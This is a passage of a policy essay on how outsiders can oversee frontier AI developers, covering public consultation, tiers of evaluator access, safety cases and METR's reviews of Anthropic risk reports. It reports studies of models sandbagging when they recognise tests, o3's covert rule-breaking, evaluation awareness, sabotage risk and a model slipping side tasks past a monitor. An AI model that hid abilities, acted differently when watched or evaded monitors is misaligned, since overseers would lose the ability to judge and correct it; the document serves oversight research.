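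But other research supports it, including the interviews with AI practitioners that Cohen and Suzor cite to argue that companies consult too narrowly. The OECD's guest author, who does fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, adds that participation often happens mostly at the design stage. Once a system is in use, control tends to return to whoever built or commissioned it.

Companies have some good reasons to limit public consultations to how their models behave. Most people have a view on how a chatbot should handle politics, and they don't need confidential information to form one. A decision about a training run might depend on confidential test results and months of technical work. A thousand people who each spend an afternoon on a consultation are unlikely to spot a flaw in a test of a model's hacking skills.

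This is a weaker explanation than it seems. People don't need confidential evidence to discuss questions that are mainly about values, such as how much risk a company should be allowed to impose on them, or whether a developer should relax a safeguard because a rival has done so. A company could put these questions to the public and leave technical experts to judge whether a given model meets the standards the public sets.

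The consultation methods may also steer companies away from the most divisive questions. Anthropic's process favoured statements that different groups could agree on, which is a reasonable way to write a constitution that many people can accept. But if participants had split evenly over whether to pause AI development, one of the biggest disagreements about AI, neither view would have made it into the constitution.

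### The case for consultation

Even so, consultation has the advantages of low cost and speed. OpenAI's ten grants totaled $1 million, which is little for a company that trains frontier models. Real power-sharing can cost much more relative to the size of a project. The OECD's guest author reports that travel, translation and payments for participants in Malawi exceed typical AI development budgets. Consultation is also fairly quick, which helps if a company wants to update its rules several times a year.

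Public consultation also reaches people whom expert review tends to miss. Safety evaluators are mostly technical specialists who look for dangers they know how to test. If a chatbot misunderstands a regional dialect or gives advice that makes no sense in a poor rural area, local people will probably notice before an evaluator does. One of OpenAI's grants funded Inclusive.AI, a project that aimed to involve underserved groups in decisions about AI.

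Consultation can bring out values that no evaluator would have written a test for. For example, a member of the public raised the concern behind the disability principle in Claude's constitution. Even a well-designed test of whether a model helps with biological weapons won't show whether it is considerate towards a blind user.

But counting opinions can also leave people out. Cohen and Suzor note that a threat to a small group may not worry the majority, even when the majority shares the underlying interest. For instance, almost everyone wants to be free from harassment, but many people never face the kind that a particular minority faces. Some companies have looked to voting systems that give extra weight to strong preferences. These help a minority that cares intensely, but offer it little protection when the majority is strongly opposed.

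### From advice to shared control

A company could turn a consultation into shared control by promising in advance to adopt the result. For example, a developer might ask a randomly chosen panel of 200 people whether it should ever release the weights of a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the developer has already agreed to follow any recommendation that two-thirds of the panel support, the panel shares control over the decision rather than only advising on it.

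Developers might worry that a panel would make a dangerous choice. They could reduce this risk by letting the panel tighten a safeguard but not loosen one, and by excluding anything unlawful. The promise would still bind the company to accept a restriction it didn't want.

A developer could make a weaker promise to respond in writing to each main recommendation by a fixed date, say whether it accepts the recommendation, and explain any refusal. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a record of challenges for internal decisions, and this promise would extend the idea to public comments. Participants would still have no power to change the decision, but anyone could see which arguments the company had no good answer to. Microsoft's promise to publish what it learned could become something like this if the company explains what it rejected and why.

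Participants also need some control over the questions. If the developer sets the whole agenda, even a binding promise may cover only issues on which it doesn't mind being overruled. A panel that could add one question of its own might ask whether the company should use a model internally before outside evaluators have tested it, which could matter more than fifty questions about the model's tone.

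Outsiders also need a role that lasts longer than the consultation, because models and risks change. In Malawi, the OECD's guest author is helping to build a crisis reporting system designed for community councils to oversee model updates and deployment decisions. It is an early experiment, and a local reporting system is much simpler to govern than a frontier model. But it gives outsiders a continuing role in decisions, which frontier developers' consultations usually do not.

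If a company can withdraw such a promise when the result is inconvenient, it still has the final decision. It could make withdrawal harder by signing a contract with an independent body that runs the panel and can enforce the contract in court. In the example above, that body could sue the developer if it released the weights after the panel had voted against doing so.

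## How much access do outsiders need to judge a model?

An independent body that can sue a developer for breaking a promise first has to know that the developer broke it. If the developer promised never to release the weights of a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, someone has to find out what each new model can do. A reviewer with a veto also needs good evidence.

A hypothetical example shows how much a veto depends on the evidence behind it. Suppose a reviewer can veto the release of any of 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. With shallow tests, the reviewer spots 3 of the dangerous models and wrongly objects to 9 of the 90 safe ones. Seven dangerous models are released, and only 3 of the 12 objections are right, so the developer has good reason to resent them. With better tests and the same veto, the reviewer might spot 8 dangerous models and wrongly object to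 4 safe ones. The reviewer still makes 12 objections, but 8 are right and only 2 dangerous models are released.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides the access outsiders would need for better tests into three parts: what an evaluator may do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluator has.

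### Model, information and time

With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model prompts and read its responses. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it further on the evaluator's own examples). With white-box access, the evaluator can also read and change activations, the numbers the model computes internally while producing an answer.

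A developer can share information about its training data, how it sets up the model for customers, its own test results and its safeguards. Even a little of this can help. An evaluator who has read the model's standing instructions can tell whether it failed a question because it lacked the knowledge or because it was instructed not to answer. At the low end, a developer might only answer yes or no to questions about its internal tests. OpenAI once gave METR this kind of assurance, saying that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.

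Time is often the scarcest of the three. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given outsiders more than that. They write that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems, because they have to rely on existing tests and don't have time to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

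A longer period also has a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model and an evaluator could spend four weeks on a version that is never released.

More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. For example, an evaluator who can see next-word probabilities needs fewer trials to get a precise result, which helps when time is short. But this doesn't always work. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves, is very hard to find with prompts alone, even for someone who has the whole training dataset. And a thousand pages of documents are of little use to an evaluator who has to report within a few days.

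### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these parts into three levels, AL1 to AL3. Each includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | What an evaluator can find | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts, with safety filters on or off; versions from different stages of training; a version that doesn't refuse requests; the model's recorded reasoning | Standing instructions, an outline of the training data, details of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests; at least 20 working days | Obvious dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Misuse of the unprotected version; leaks about safeguards |
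| AL2 | Fine-tuning, next-word probabilities, control over how the model selects words, the safety filters' responses | Internal test methods and technical settings; at least 20 working days | Abilities that prompts miss, and more precise estimates of ability | Leaks of ways around the safeguards; clues to the model's size and design |
| AL3 | Activations, freely designed further training, the safety filters themselves | Full internal test reports, the contents of the training data, rules on staff access; more than 20 working days | Hidden behaviour and backdoors | Theft of training methods, parts of the model or even its weights |

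They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for models much more capable than their predecessors. AL3 might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation. Giving an outsider a veto would often make release depend on their evaluation, so anyone who proposes a veto should probably also ask for something close to AL3.

The EU code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term precisely. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to three standards mentioned in the code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. This is their interpretation, and others may disagree. They worked from public documents, so some evaluators may have had more access than anyone has reported.

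Many evaluations fall short of AL1 because it requires 20 days of access. An evaluator who gets an unprotected model and its full reasoning for three days has most of the tools in AL1 but very little time to use them. The researchers think companies could clearly provide AL2 today. As of January 2026, though, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private. This may soon change. OpenAI has signed agreements with four evaluators, and one of them, Goodfire, will analyse models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

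### Does the model hide a dangerous ability?

Suppose a developer believes its new model can't break into hospital networks and asks an evaluator to check. The evaluator sets up 100 mock attacks, and the model completes 3. The model may lack the skill, its safeguards may be stopping it, or it may recognise the test and perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

1. Prompts alone. The evaluator can reword the requests, split them into harmless-looking steps or pretend to be a security engineer. If one of these tricks works, it proves that the model has the skill. If none does, the evaluator has learned little, because there are far more possible prompts than anyone could try.

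2. A version without safeguards. The developer provides a copy that doesn't refuse requests and turns off the safety filters. If the score rises from 3 to 30, the safeguards were hiding much of the model's ability, and the evaluator knows what a criminal could do after getting past them. If it stays at 3, the model either lacks the skill or is sandbagging.

3. The recorded reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, known as a chain of thought. The evaluator might find a passage in which the model notes that the hospital looks fake and decides to fail. But a model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it.

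4. Fine-tuning. The evaluator trains the model on a few solved attacks and then tests it on different ones. If the score jumps to 40, the skill was probably there all along. However, training can also teach a skill, so the evaluator should give the same examples to an older model that is known to lack it. If only the new model improves, sandbagging becomes a more likely explanation.

5. The internals. The evaluator looks for patterns of activations that appear when the model recognises a test, and suppresses them. If the model then completes 40 attacks, it was probably holding back. If it still completes 3 after all five steps, the developer's claim looks much stronger, though the evaluator could have missed the relevant pattern.

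Evidence supports the last three steps. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, by OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers removed passages from o3's reasoning in which it speculated about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Suspecting a test therefore made the model take fewer covert actions. The experiment required editing o3's reasoning, so an evaluator who could only read that reasoning couldn't have run it.

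Outsiders can also miss a lot if they only read a model's reasoning. When Anthropic examined the internals of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unwritten awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, while the model put such awareness into words at a rate of 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. These experiments concerned conduct, not hidden hacking skills, but they used the method in step 5.

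Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators should by default get the same kinds of access as a company's own testers. Apollo is itself an evaluator and would benefit from more access, although much of its evidence comes from Anthropic. The worked example also supports this conclusion. An evaluator can show that a model is dangerous with one good prompt, but needs much more before anyone should rely on its assurance that a model is safe.

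### What evaluators have received

In March 2023 METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, published its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR later said that nobody should regard this work as an audit. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and neither company had formally committed to take the results into account. It also didn't have enough access, since it couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 and never saw the final version, which had improved in ways relevant to the tests.

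Access has since improved. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside teams tested GPT-5 for risks including cyberattacks and deception. OpenAI gave cybersecurity and biology testers versions with and without safeguards, and let several organisations read the model's reasoning. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a good part of the access AL1 calls for: the final version, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk.

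The effects of outside testing are harder to identify. OpenAI's best example is gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. The worry was that criminals could fine-tune the model to help with biological or cyber attacks, so OpenAI tried this itself and asked outside experts to review its methods over several weeks. It changed the final fine-tuning process in response. Unlike the organizers of most public consultations, OpenAI also published a list of the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others.

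Before launching ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI also asked experts to try their own biological scenarios on a model that answers any request. The experts scored how much the model would help a novice, and OpenAI included their judgments in its assessment for release. The company says outside testing has shaped its deployment decisions, but in its account it doesn't name any release that it delayed or stopped as a result.

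Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published with this account, results from an unreleased model are confidential, and testers need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. In the earlier example, a reviewer who thought a release on 1 June was a mistake couldn't publish the evidence in May without the company's permission. Even after the release, the reviewer would have to submit the work for approval. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went through OpenAI's communications and legal teams.

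According to Anthropic's system card (a published report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research received an early version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo decided that it couldn't learn much more without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment and endorsed a statement that its testing shouldn't count as evidence for or against the model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend.

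The UK institute tested an early version of the same model for three working days and found no attempts to sabotage safety research. The model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, but when asked which of two conversations was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time. The institute warned that the model might therefore behave differently in real use.

Both evaluators openly said what they couldn't establish, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it. Anthropic still released Opus 4.6 in February. If the release had required Apollo's agreement, the lack of a verdict would have delayed it until somebody ran the missing experiments. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer could treat that lack as one more uncertainty and go ahead with the release.

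METR negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' raw reasoning and see a wide range of non-public information. The companies decided which of that information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the report. They received a draft for notice and comment a week before the planned publication date.

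The companies kept some power in other ways. Any of them could have withdrawn before approving the use of its information, and the public would not have found out. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admits that it wanted to protect its working relationships with the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. An evaluator with a legal right to return the following year would have less reason to protect those relationships.

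### Why companies limit access

Companies limit access mainly to prevent theft of a model's weights, prevent misuse, protect trade secrets and save staff time. Theft would probably do the most lasting damage, because a thief could remove the safeguards and pass on copies. Attackers also target evaluators. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. METR (2026) disclosed that in May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its systems that it had exposed by mistake. Neither incident did much harm, but METR considered both near misses and spent more on security.

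Evaluators can work without a copy of the weights, either through a connection to the developer's servers or in a secure room on its premises. Some risk remains, because next-word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and fuller access to the internals might let an attacker reconstruct more of it. This risk is a good reason to do AL3 work on site, where the company can control the equipment and record what evaluators do, but a much weaker reason to refuse AL2.

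A dishonest evaluator could also use a model without safeguards to plan an actual cyberattack. Companies can reduce this risk by vetting staff, issuing temporary accounts and keeping logs. OpenAI already gives some evaluators versions with fewer safeguards, so it evidently considers the risk manageable.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with. An evaluator who works for several developers might carry know-how from one to another, even by accident. A person familiar with the laboratories' past dealings told Reuters, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, a company that withholds its training methods to protect itself from rivals may also be withholding information that would explain a model's dangerous behavior.

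One way to protect sensitive information is to limit who sees it. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to material that only particular people inside METR may see. Apollo Research suggests that an independent evaluator could examine sensitive internals and publish only its conclusion. This keeps the internals confidential, but everyone else has to trust the evaluator's judgment.

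Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private. If a developer sees them, it can train the model to answer them, deliberately or not. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that any arrangement has to protect both sides. Secure enclaves, a type of protected computing environment, might eventually let an evaluator run a private test on a private model. Charnock and colleagues note that such tools first need to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate.

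Outside access also takes staff time, since someone at the company has to set it up, answer questions and supervise visits. Standard contracts and a single point of contact would reduce this work. So would tiered access, because a minor update doesn't need a month of white-box testing. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for its outside evaluators, according to Reuters.

None of these remedies does much about the delay, and twenty working days is a long time if a rival is about to release a similar model. A developer could give outsiders earlier versions while training continues and leave only a final check for the end. This would also catch problems that a last-minute test misses. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, long before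 release.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage the security and staffing problems with methods that other industries already use. That seems right for AL2. They also suggest that the benefits of expanding access might outweigh the drawbacks, because companies often volunteer for outside assessments. This is less convincing, because a company may gladly accept a week of prompting, which is easy to provide and looks good, and still lose more than it gains from a month of white-box testing. Much of the benefit of the deeper tests would go to the public, while the company would bear most of the burden.

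### Research without an invitation

Outsiders can evaluate some models without the developer's cooperation. METR's *Featured Research* lists evaluations that METR carried out in 2025, with no company involvement, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Both developers publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune those models and examine their internals. This gives outsiders much of the model access in AL3, but they still lack the developer's information about training and internal tests, and they can start only after the weights are public.

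With a closed model, uninvited researchers have to use the version that customers get. Its filters may hide what the model can do, and usage limits may keep them from running enough trials. If they try to get past the safeguards, they may break the company's terms of service and risk losing their accounts or facing a lawsuit.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a two-part safe harbour for outside safety researchers. The legal part is a promise by the company not to sue those who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. The technical part protects their accounts from suspension. Because a company might be tempted to decide that its harshest critics aren't acting in good faith, the proposal also considers letting independent bodies such as universities vouch for researchers, and giving researchers a fair way to appeal suspensions.

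A safe harbour would put little burden on companies and wouldn't require them to share trade secrets. But a criminal could pose as a researcher, and a company would still need to stop anyone who used its model for a real attack. Writing the safe harbour into law would make it harder to withdraw.

Uninvited researchers have an advantage over most invited evaluators because they haven't signed an NDA. In the hospital example, they could only take the first step, sending prompts to a model with its filters on. But if they got it to attack a mock hospital network, they could report the flaw, give the company time to fix it, and then publish without asking for approval.

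## Can outsiders check a safety case that stays confidential?

An uninvited researcher who gets a model to attack a mock hospital network can publish the flaw. But a developer usually has several reasons for believing a model is safe, and one flaw may not refute them all. A safety case puts those reasons in one place so that others can check them. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

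A safety case applies only to the use it describes, so a convincing case for selling access to a model on the company's own servers doesn't cover publishing its weights. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and it applies safety cases to internal use as well. But the strength of an explanation depends on its evidence, and developers keep much of that evidence confidential.

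### How a safety case is built

A safety case begins with a top claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer divides this claim into sub-claims, gives evidence for each, and argues that together they are enough to support the top claim. A good case also lists the known ways it could fail, which safety engineers call defeaters. Reviewers need to check the argument as much as the evidence, because a case can have strong evidence for every sub-claim and still leave out a serious risk.

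In an invented example, a developer claims that selling access to its model through its own servers for six months will add very little to the risk of criminals breaking into hospital networks. It argues that to use the model, a criminal would need either a customer account or a stolen copy. Sub-claims 1 to 3 deal with customer accounts, and sub-claim 4 with theft. Before publishing the safety case, the developer blacks out the evidence for sub-claims 2 and 4.

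| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could fail | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model is a poor hacker even without safeguards | It completed 12 of 100 mock attacks | The model did badly on purpose | Claim and evidence |
| 2. Filters stop nearly all requests for help with an attack | They blocked 1,920 of 2,000 attempts by hired testers (96%) | Criminals use a trick that the testers seldom tried | Claim only |
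| 3. Staff quickly close the accounts of attackers who get past the filters | They found 45 of 50 staged attackers within an hour | An hour is long enough to do damage | Claim and evidence |
| 4. Thieves can't steal the weights | A security firm spent two weeks trying and failed | An employee helps the thieves | Claim only |

A public reader can work out how much depends on the missing evidence. If criminals with customer accounts made 1,000 attempts and the company closed no accounts, about 120 would succeed without filters. If the filters stopped 96% of the attempts, 40 would get through and about 5 would succeed. If they stopped only half, about 60 would succeed. The reader can't tell which figure is closer to the truth, and must take the company's word that the weights are secure. The reader can therefore conclude only that the case is sound if the developer is right about sub-claims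 2 and 4. The reader can still find gaps in the argument, such as the lack of any sub-claim about employees who use an unfiltered version at work.

A reviewer with the full text learns much more. Suppose the test records show that 1,900 of the 2,000 attempts used familiar tricks, and the filters blocked them all. The other 100 used a new trick, and 80 got through. The 96% figure is accurate but misleading, because criminals will copy whatever works. If criminals used the new trick in all 1,000 attempts, 800 would get past the filters and about 96 would succeed. The reviewer can report, without describing the trick, that the evidence doesn't support sub-claim 2, but the developer can still release the model.

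A body with the full text and the power to stop a release would reach the same conclusion, but it could hold the release until the developer blocked the trick and repeated the test. Even if it saw only the public version, it could refuse to accept sub-claims whose evidence it hadn't read, which would give the developer a strong reason to hand over the records.

### Why companies withhold evidence

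Anthropic said it redacted text from its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 because some of it would directly increase the risk of misuse and some would reveal more commercially sensitive information than the public benefit justified. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, also lists personal privacy and legal obligations, such as export controls and contracts with other companies, as reasons for redaction.

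These are often good reasons. In the invented case, publishing the filter records would show criminals the new trick, and publishing the security firm's report would help thieves plan a break-in. Companies also have a more self-interested reason to be careful. A document in which staff admit to a weakness could help someone who later sues the company, so its lawyers may prefer a vague sentence or no document at all.

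The redacted parts of a safety case often contain the evidence its argument depends on, because useful evidence is specific. A developer can publish the claim that its filters stop nearly all attacks, but to test that claim, readers need to know which attacks the testers tried and which ones worked. Attackers would want the same information. Details of training methods pose the same problem because competitors would want them.

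### METR reads the full text

On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR an unredacted draft of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The company defined sabotage as harmful actions, such as poisoning the training data of future models, that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

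METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the material Anthropic shared with METR: the full text of the risk report, a critical review by one of Anthropic's own teams, sample data from its behavioural tests, and the internal evidence behind its finding that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

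Anthropic had to correct at least one of those answers. It first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may simply stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reader of the public version probably couldn't have prompted this revision, since the question arose from a confidential exchange.

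METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. It raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues in an earlier version of its review. The published version has 9 minor and 3 significant issues, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the original ones. METR's main remaining disagreement was that Opus 4 might act on bad goals by something like instinct, without reasoning that a monitor could read. It considered this unlikely in a model with such limited abilities.

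Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound and fairly balanced against the public's interest in transparency, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. METR described the redactions as relatively small and confirmed that the public version marked each one where it occurred. The redactions covered details of how Anthropic filters data, trains its models and conducts research, and how its models differ from one another.

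METR considered the redactions justified, but some of the redacted information mattered to its assessment. To help rule out a sudden jump in ability, METR used Anthropic's estimate of the increase in effective computing power between training an earlier model and training Opus 4, along with its description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Anthropic kept the figure confidential but, on METR's recommendation, said in the public version that it had shared the estimate.

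METR had no direct way to verify the computing estimates. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's checklist answers, to see whether their accounts matched, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement, although it made no changes. Both models were already on sale by then, so the review could improve the report but not influence the decision to release them.

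### The later reviews

In March 2026, METR published two reviews of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the original text and one of a revised version. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026), which covers the revised version, discusses five redacted passages, four of which Anthropic had withheld to protect intellectual property. METR found that one of these four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought that Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside.

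The redactions mattered less than the private correspondence. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and the answers led it to drop or soften several criticisms. For some of these, readers learn only that private correspondence resolved the issue. In one reply, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in an experiment that tested whether Opus 4.6 could slip suspicious side tasks past a monitor, and said that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's skill at this, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in other experiments. It did not assess whether Anthropic should have put such information in the report, and a count of redactions would not reveal that it had been left out.

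METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. METR also said it was more confident because people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who had to approve the model before release would not have had that evidence.

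On 8 May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of part of another Anthropic report, on the risk that its models might automate research and dangerously speed up progress in AI or other fields. METR had no specific redactions to assess this time, but outsiders still couldn't check the main evidence, an internal survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

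Anthropic had written that none of the 16 employees it surveyed believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that five of them had initially given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted the five to clarify, and one never directly answered the question. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who saw a 40% chance would have given the same answer as one who saw a 1% chance. METR concluded that the evidence was inadequate to show that the risk was very low, but still agreed that it was, largely because of its own tests and months of public use. It expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey.

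This may be the most useful of the reviews, because METR accepted the conclusion but rejected the argument for it. A company could easily quote only the acceptance. Anthropic could also have kept the whole review from the public, because in 2026 it could veto publication of both this review and the one on Opus 4.6. It did let METR say throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if none was published.

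### When Anthropic has to ask for a review

Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 24 February 2026, gave outside review a formal role. Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. Anthropic said it would work toward full outside review, but made it compulsory only when two conditions hold.

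The report has to cover a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It also has to be "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (trustees with a role in choosing the board) can each decide that a report meets this description.

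Both conditions leave gaps. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable. And a company can redact nothing and still make a report impossible to check by summarising a survey and withholding the answers, as METR's May review illustrates.

If the conditions are met, the reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, redacted only where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require it. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer assesses the evidence and reasoning, and judges the redactions on the same four points METR used in 2025. Apart from confidential information, reviewers can publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review. But the chief executive and the policy officer approve the report and any plans that depend on it, and they don't have to wait for the reviewer. In version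 3.0, Anthropic says only that it will try to move the review ahead of the board's.

Anthropic (2026) strengthened the Trust's role in April. The Trust can now request an outside review and must approve the reviewer. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the report published in August. However, Reuters reported in October that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons after publishing a pilot review of the previous report. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* suggests that METR has since questioned the methodology of a risk report while affirming that the risk is low.

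The August report contained an example of what outsiders can miss. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had not covered these contractor conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this. Anyone who had relied on a sub-claim that the filters were always on would have been wrong for eleven months, however carefully they had read the test results. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting. To catch this kind of error, a reviewer would need to see the systems in operation as well as the documents.

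### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases earlier, before frontier training runs continue. This timing makes sense because a model can cause harm during training, as OpenAI's incidents show.

A training case is harder to write than a release case because the model keeps changing. Suppose that halfway through a run, the model completes 4 of the 100 mock hospital attacks. Besides reporting that score, the developer has to argue that the model won't become dangerous before the next test, or that staff will notice and stop the run in time. A stronger case would state in advance that training stops if the score reaches 10 and name the person who stops it. Much of the evidence would concern training methods, which companies guard closely, so the public version might contain very little.

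The proposal's value to outsiders depends on who can reject a safety case. If OpenAI reviews training cases the way it reviews deployments under its 2025 framework, its chief executive will decide whether to accept them, so the company will be judging its own case. OpenAI might invite outsiders to comment, but they could not keep a training run on hold. The proposal would still make OpenAI explain its reasoning to itself more carefully, which is worthwhile.

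### Ways to disclose part of a case

The remedy METR's work has tested most is a cleared reviewer who reads everything and publishes a verdict. This works well for questions that a careful reader can settle, such as whether a survey supports a conclusion. But the verdict can be hard to interpret. "The risk is very low" could mean that the evidence was convincing, or that the reviewer had other reasons to agree. METR addresses this well by giving separate ratings for the evidence, the reasoning and its own agreement with each claim. A reviewer of the invented case could use the same method to reject sub-claim 2 without revealing the trick.

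Companies can also write versions with different levels of detail for different readers. Anthropic already does something like this, with a redacted version for the public and a full one for reviewers and many employees. Another version could tell hospitals what kinds of attack to prepare for and leave out the filter records, which they don't need. Each added version increases the chance of a leak and the work of keeping the versions consistent. Giving employees the full version also helps because staff who know the systems can object if the public version misleads.

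A published log of redactions is much easier to produce. For each redaction, it would list the subject, the reason, who approved it and the sub-claim affected. In the invented case, the log would show that the developer had withheld the evidence for sub-claims 2 and 4, so readers would know what to ask about. A reviewer could then confirm whether the gaps matter. METR did this in one sentence of its report on four companies, stating that apart from the exceptions it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A log can't cover evidence that nobody wrote down or private answers that never became part of the case.

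Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a rule that would cover more of these gaps. They want companies to keep records of their decisions, and a company could keep the content of a record secret but never its existence. A supervisor would read the whole record, while the public would read a summary. The company would have to give a reason and a time limit for anything it left out. A developer couldn't quietly drop an unfavourable review, because people would know it existed. The rule does little to help them judge whether the review was right.

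These methods work best together, though none of them stops a release. A log shows the public what is missing, a reviewer tells them whether it matters, and a rule requiring disclosure that a document exists makes it harder to hide the reviewer's conclusion.

### What clinical trials suggest

Medicine has long dealt with a similar problem. During a large trial, an independent data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians may look at confidential interim results, including which patients received the treatment. It can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. If the interim results were public, patients might drop out and doctors might treat the two groups differently, which would spoil the trial.

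Under 2006 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, the committee advises the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, but the sponsor normally makes the final decision. Sponsors usually follow a recommendation to stop for safety. In 2002, for example, the committee for a US trial of combined hormone therapy in more than 16,000 women recommended stopping after breast cancer cases passed a limit the trial's designers had set in advance. The sponsor, the National Institutes of Health, stopped the trial.

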